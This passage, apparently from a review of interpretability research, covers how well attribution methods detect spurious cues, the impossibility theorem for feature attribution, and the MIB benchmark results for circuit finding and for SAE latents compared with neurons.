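Tests with planted cues can also make the task too easy, since the person reading the maps usually knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods when the user doesn't know the cue in advance. The methods were ineffective at revealing the cue, especially when it was something like a blurred background, which has no clear location to highlight. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

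### Can people recognise reliance on a black border?

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) helps people detect a planted cue. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. They then produced explanations from both classifiers for pictures with the border and asked participants whether it had affected the prediction. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. The table shows three of the methods:

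| Explanation | Recognised that the border mattered (%) | Recognised that it didn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Participants who saw CRP explanations were significantly more accurate than those who saw any of the other methods, which also included LRP and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance, yet they reported the highest confidence, at about 77%, compared with 76% for CRP. Participants also rated the maps from integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest, and CRP's explanations as the least clear. Confidence and clarity ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation helped people.

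With every method, participants were better at detecting reliance on the border than at ruling it out. Even with CRP, they thought the border mattered in 27.4% of the cases where it didn't, compared with 47.4% for Grad-CAM. Seeing the border in a heat map seems to make people suspect that the classifier uses it, whether or not it does.

Achtibat and colleagues note that the participants may have differed in their technical knowledge. They also note that participants knew in advance which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that CRP would help people discover an unexpected one. CRP's participants saw example images as well as heat maps, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from CRP's scores and how much from the examples.

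### When an attribution can't answer the question

A whole class of attribution methods cannot answer certain questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine what an input's attribution reveals about the effect of changing that input somewhat, such as whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that attributions add up to the change in the output from the baseline. The second, which they call linearity, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution is the same as if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

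An example with a single input shows the difficulty. Completeness alone then determines the attribution, which is the output at x minus the output at the baseline. With x = 2 and a baseline of 0, four simple models give:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
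| \|x − 1\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but a small increase in x raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. The fourth model has an attribution of zero even though its output responds to x.

The general proof uses the same idea to construct a model with any given behaviour near x and any given attribution. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user asks about, because otherwise adjusting the attribution would alter the behaviour in that range. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any relevant behaviour near x with a piecewise linear function elsewhere, which is a mild requirement for ReLU networks.

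Under these assumptions, no rule that uses only the attribution can reliably distinguish two behaviours of the model near x. On the models where a rule does worst, its rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. We therefore can't conclude from a positive attribution that increasing the input would raise the output, or from a zero attribution that the output doesn't depend on the input.

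This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and other methods that examine only the area around x sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Each image input was a single pixel, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a heat map finds the right region.

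Several options remain despite the theorem. These methods correctly describe the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient gives the right answer for a small enough change. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion, which isn't a complete method.

Another check is to run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

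### Benchmarking methods that find circuits

For components inside language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provide common tests on four models. One part compares methods for finding circuits. A method scores the connections between components, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to all of them. It replaces what the other connections carry with values from a counterfactual input, a similar prompt that usually has a different answer. With m as the logit difference between the two answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

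f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing kept))

If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 when nothing is kept and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75. The benchmark combines the results for different circuit sizes into two scores. The first is the area under the curve of f, which is larger for circuits that promote the right answer more strongly, even if they exceed the whole model. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave more like the whole model, so lower is better.

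Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a known circuit for choosing between two names. There they could measure directly how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the rest, using AUROC. The table shows this result and the distance from the whole model in three other cases:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
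|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Same, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Same, gradients averaged between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Attribution patching with gradients averaged between two inputs did best overall across all models and tasks. Methods that select whole components did worse, partly because selecting a component also includes all its connections.

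Exact patching had excellent faithfulness on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is slow. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can miss connections that back each other up. The best method overall was slightly worse than ordinary attribution patching at recovering the known circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections, although one small model is too little evidence to rank methods by how well they recover a true circuit.

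*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Averaging the scores of several methods gave the strongest circuits by the first measure. On the name task in GPT-2, this scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the best overall method in the original study and 2.30 for exact patching. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data and chose the rest more carefully. Its circuits were often closest to the whole model, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the original study's best overall method. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly the best.

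### Are SAE latents better than neurons?

The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find the features that represent a given variable. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. If so, copying the features for the carry from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such interventions that produce the expected output.

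For SAE latents and neurons, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the features that worked best. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own directions, and replaced the whole vector as a simple comparison. The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Features | City's continent, Gemma-2 | Position of the right choice, Gemma-2 | Carried 1, Llama-3.1 |
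|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75 (85) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) |
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) |

SAE latents scored lower on average than neurons in all 16 comparisons in Mueller and colleagues' main results. In the best layer, latents scored higher in three comparisons, each time by one point. These results give no reason to prefer SAE latents to neurons for locating a known variable, although the researchers used public SAEs and other SAEs might do better. The test also covers only variables that people specified in advance, whereas one reason to train an SAE is to find features that nobody has thought of.

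DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions by maximising the benchmark's score, although the benchmark then tests them on new examples. The low scores for the carried 1 are also hard to interpret, because the methods may have missed the variable or the models may add numbers in some other way.

In the shared task, one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions, which raised the average score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70. A simpler version without an extra network layer did equally well there, but it didn't improve on DAS for the carried 1.

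Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't represent, because the methods may compute the variable themselves. Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to show the same weakness in probes, which could memorise random tags. A similar control would be to run the nonlinear method on a model with random weights. If the method still scored well, a high score on the trained model would be weak evidence that the model represents the variable.
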